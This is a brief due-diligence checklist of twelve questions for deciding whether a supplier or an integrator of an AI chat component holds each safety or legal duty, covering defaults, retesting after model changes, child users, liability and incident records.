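Answer each question "yes", "no" or "unknown" for every duty, and keep a dated copy of the evidence.

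1. Can the company that holds the duty carry it out?
2. Do the supplier's terms and setup guide agree about who holds it?
3. Would a developer who stops reading at the first working version learn of it?
4. Does the component perform the duty, as far as it can, with nothing configured?
5. If someone has weakened a default, is there a record of who did so and why?
6. Does the finished app perform the duty on a fresh device and late in a long conversation?
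7. Has someone repeated the tests since the last change of library, model or settings?
8. Does the integrator know which supplier and version it uses, and who runs the model?
9. Can the supplier show a case in which its own checks found a breach and it acted?
10. Does the supplier know in writing if the users are children?
11. Do both companies know who is liable for the data and for an injury, and could the integrator pay?
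12. Can an end user report a problem, and will the records still exist when someone investigates?
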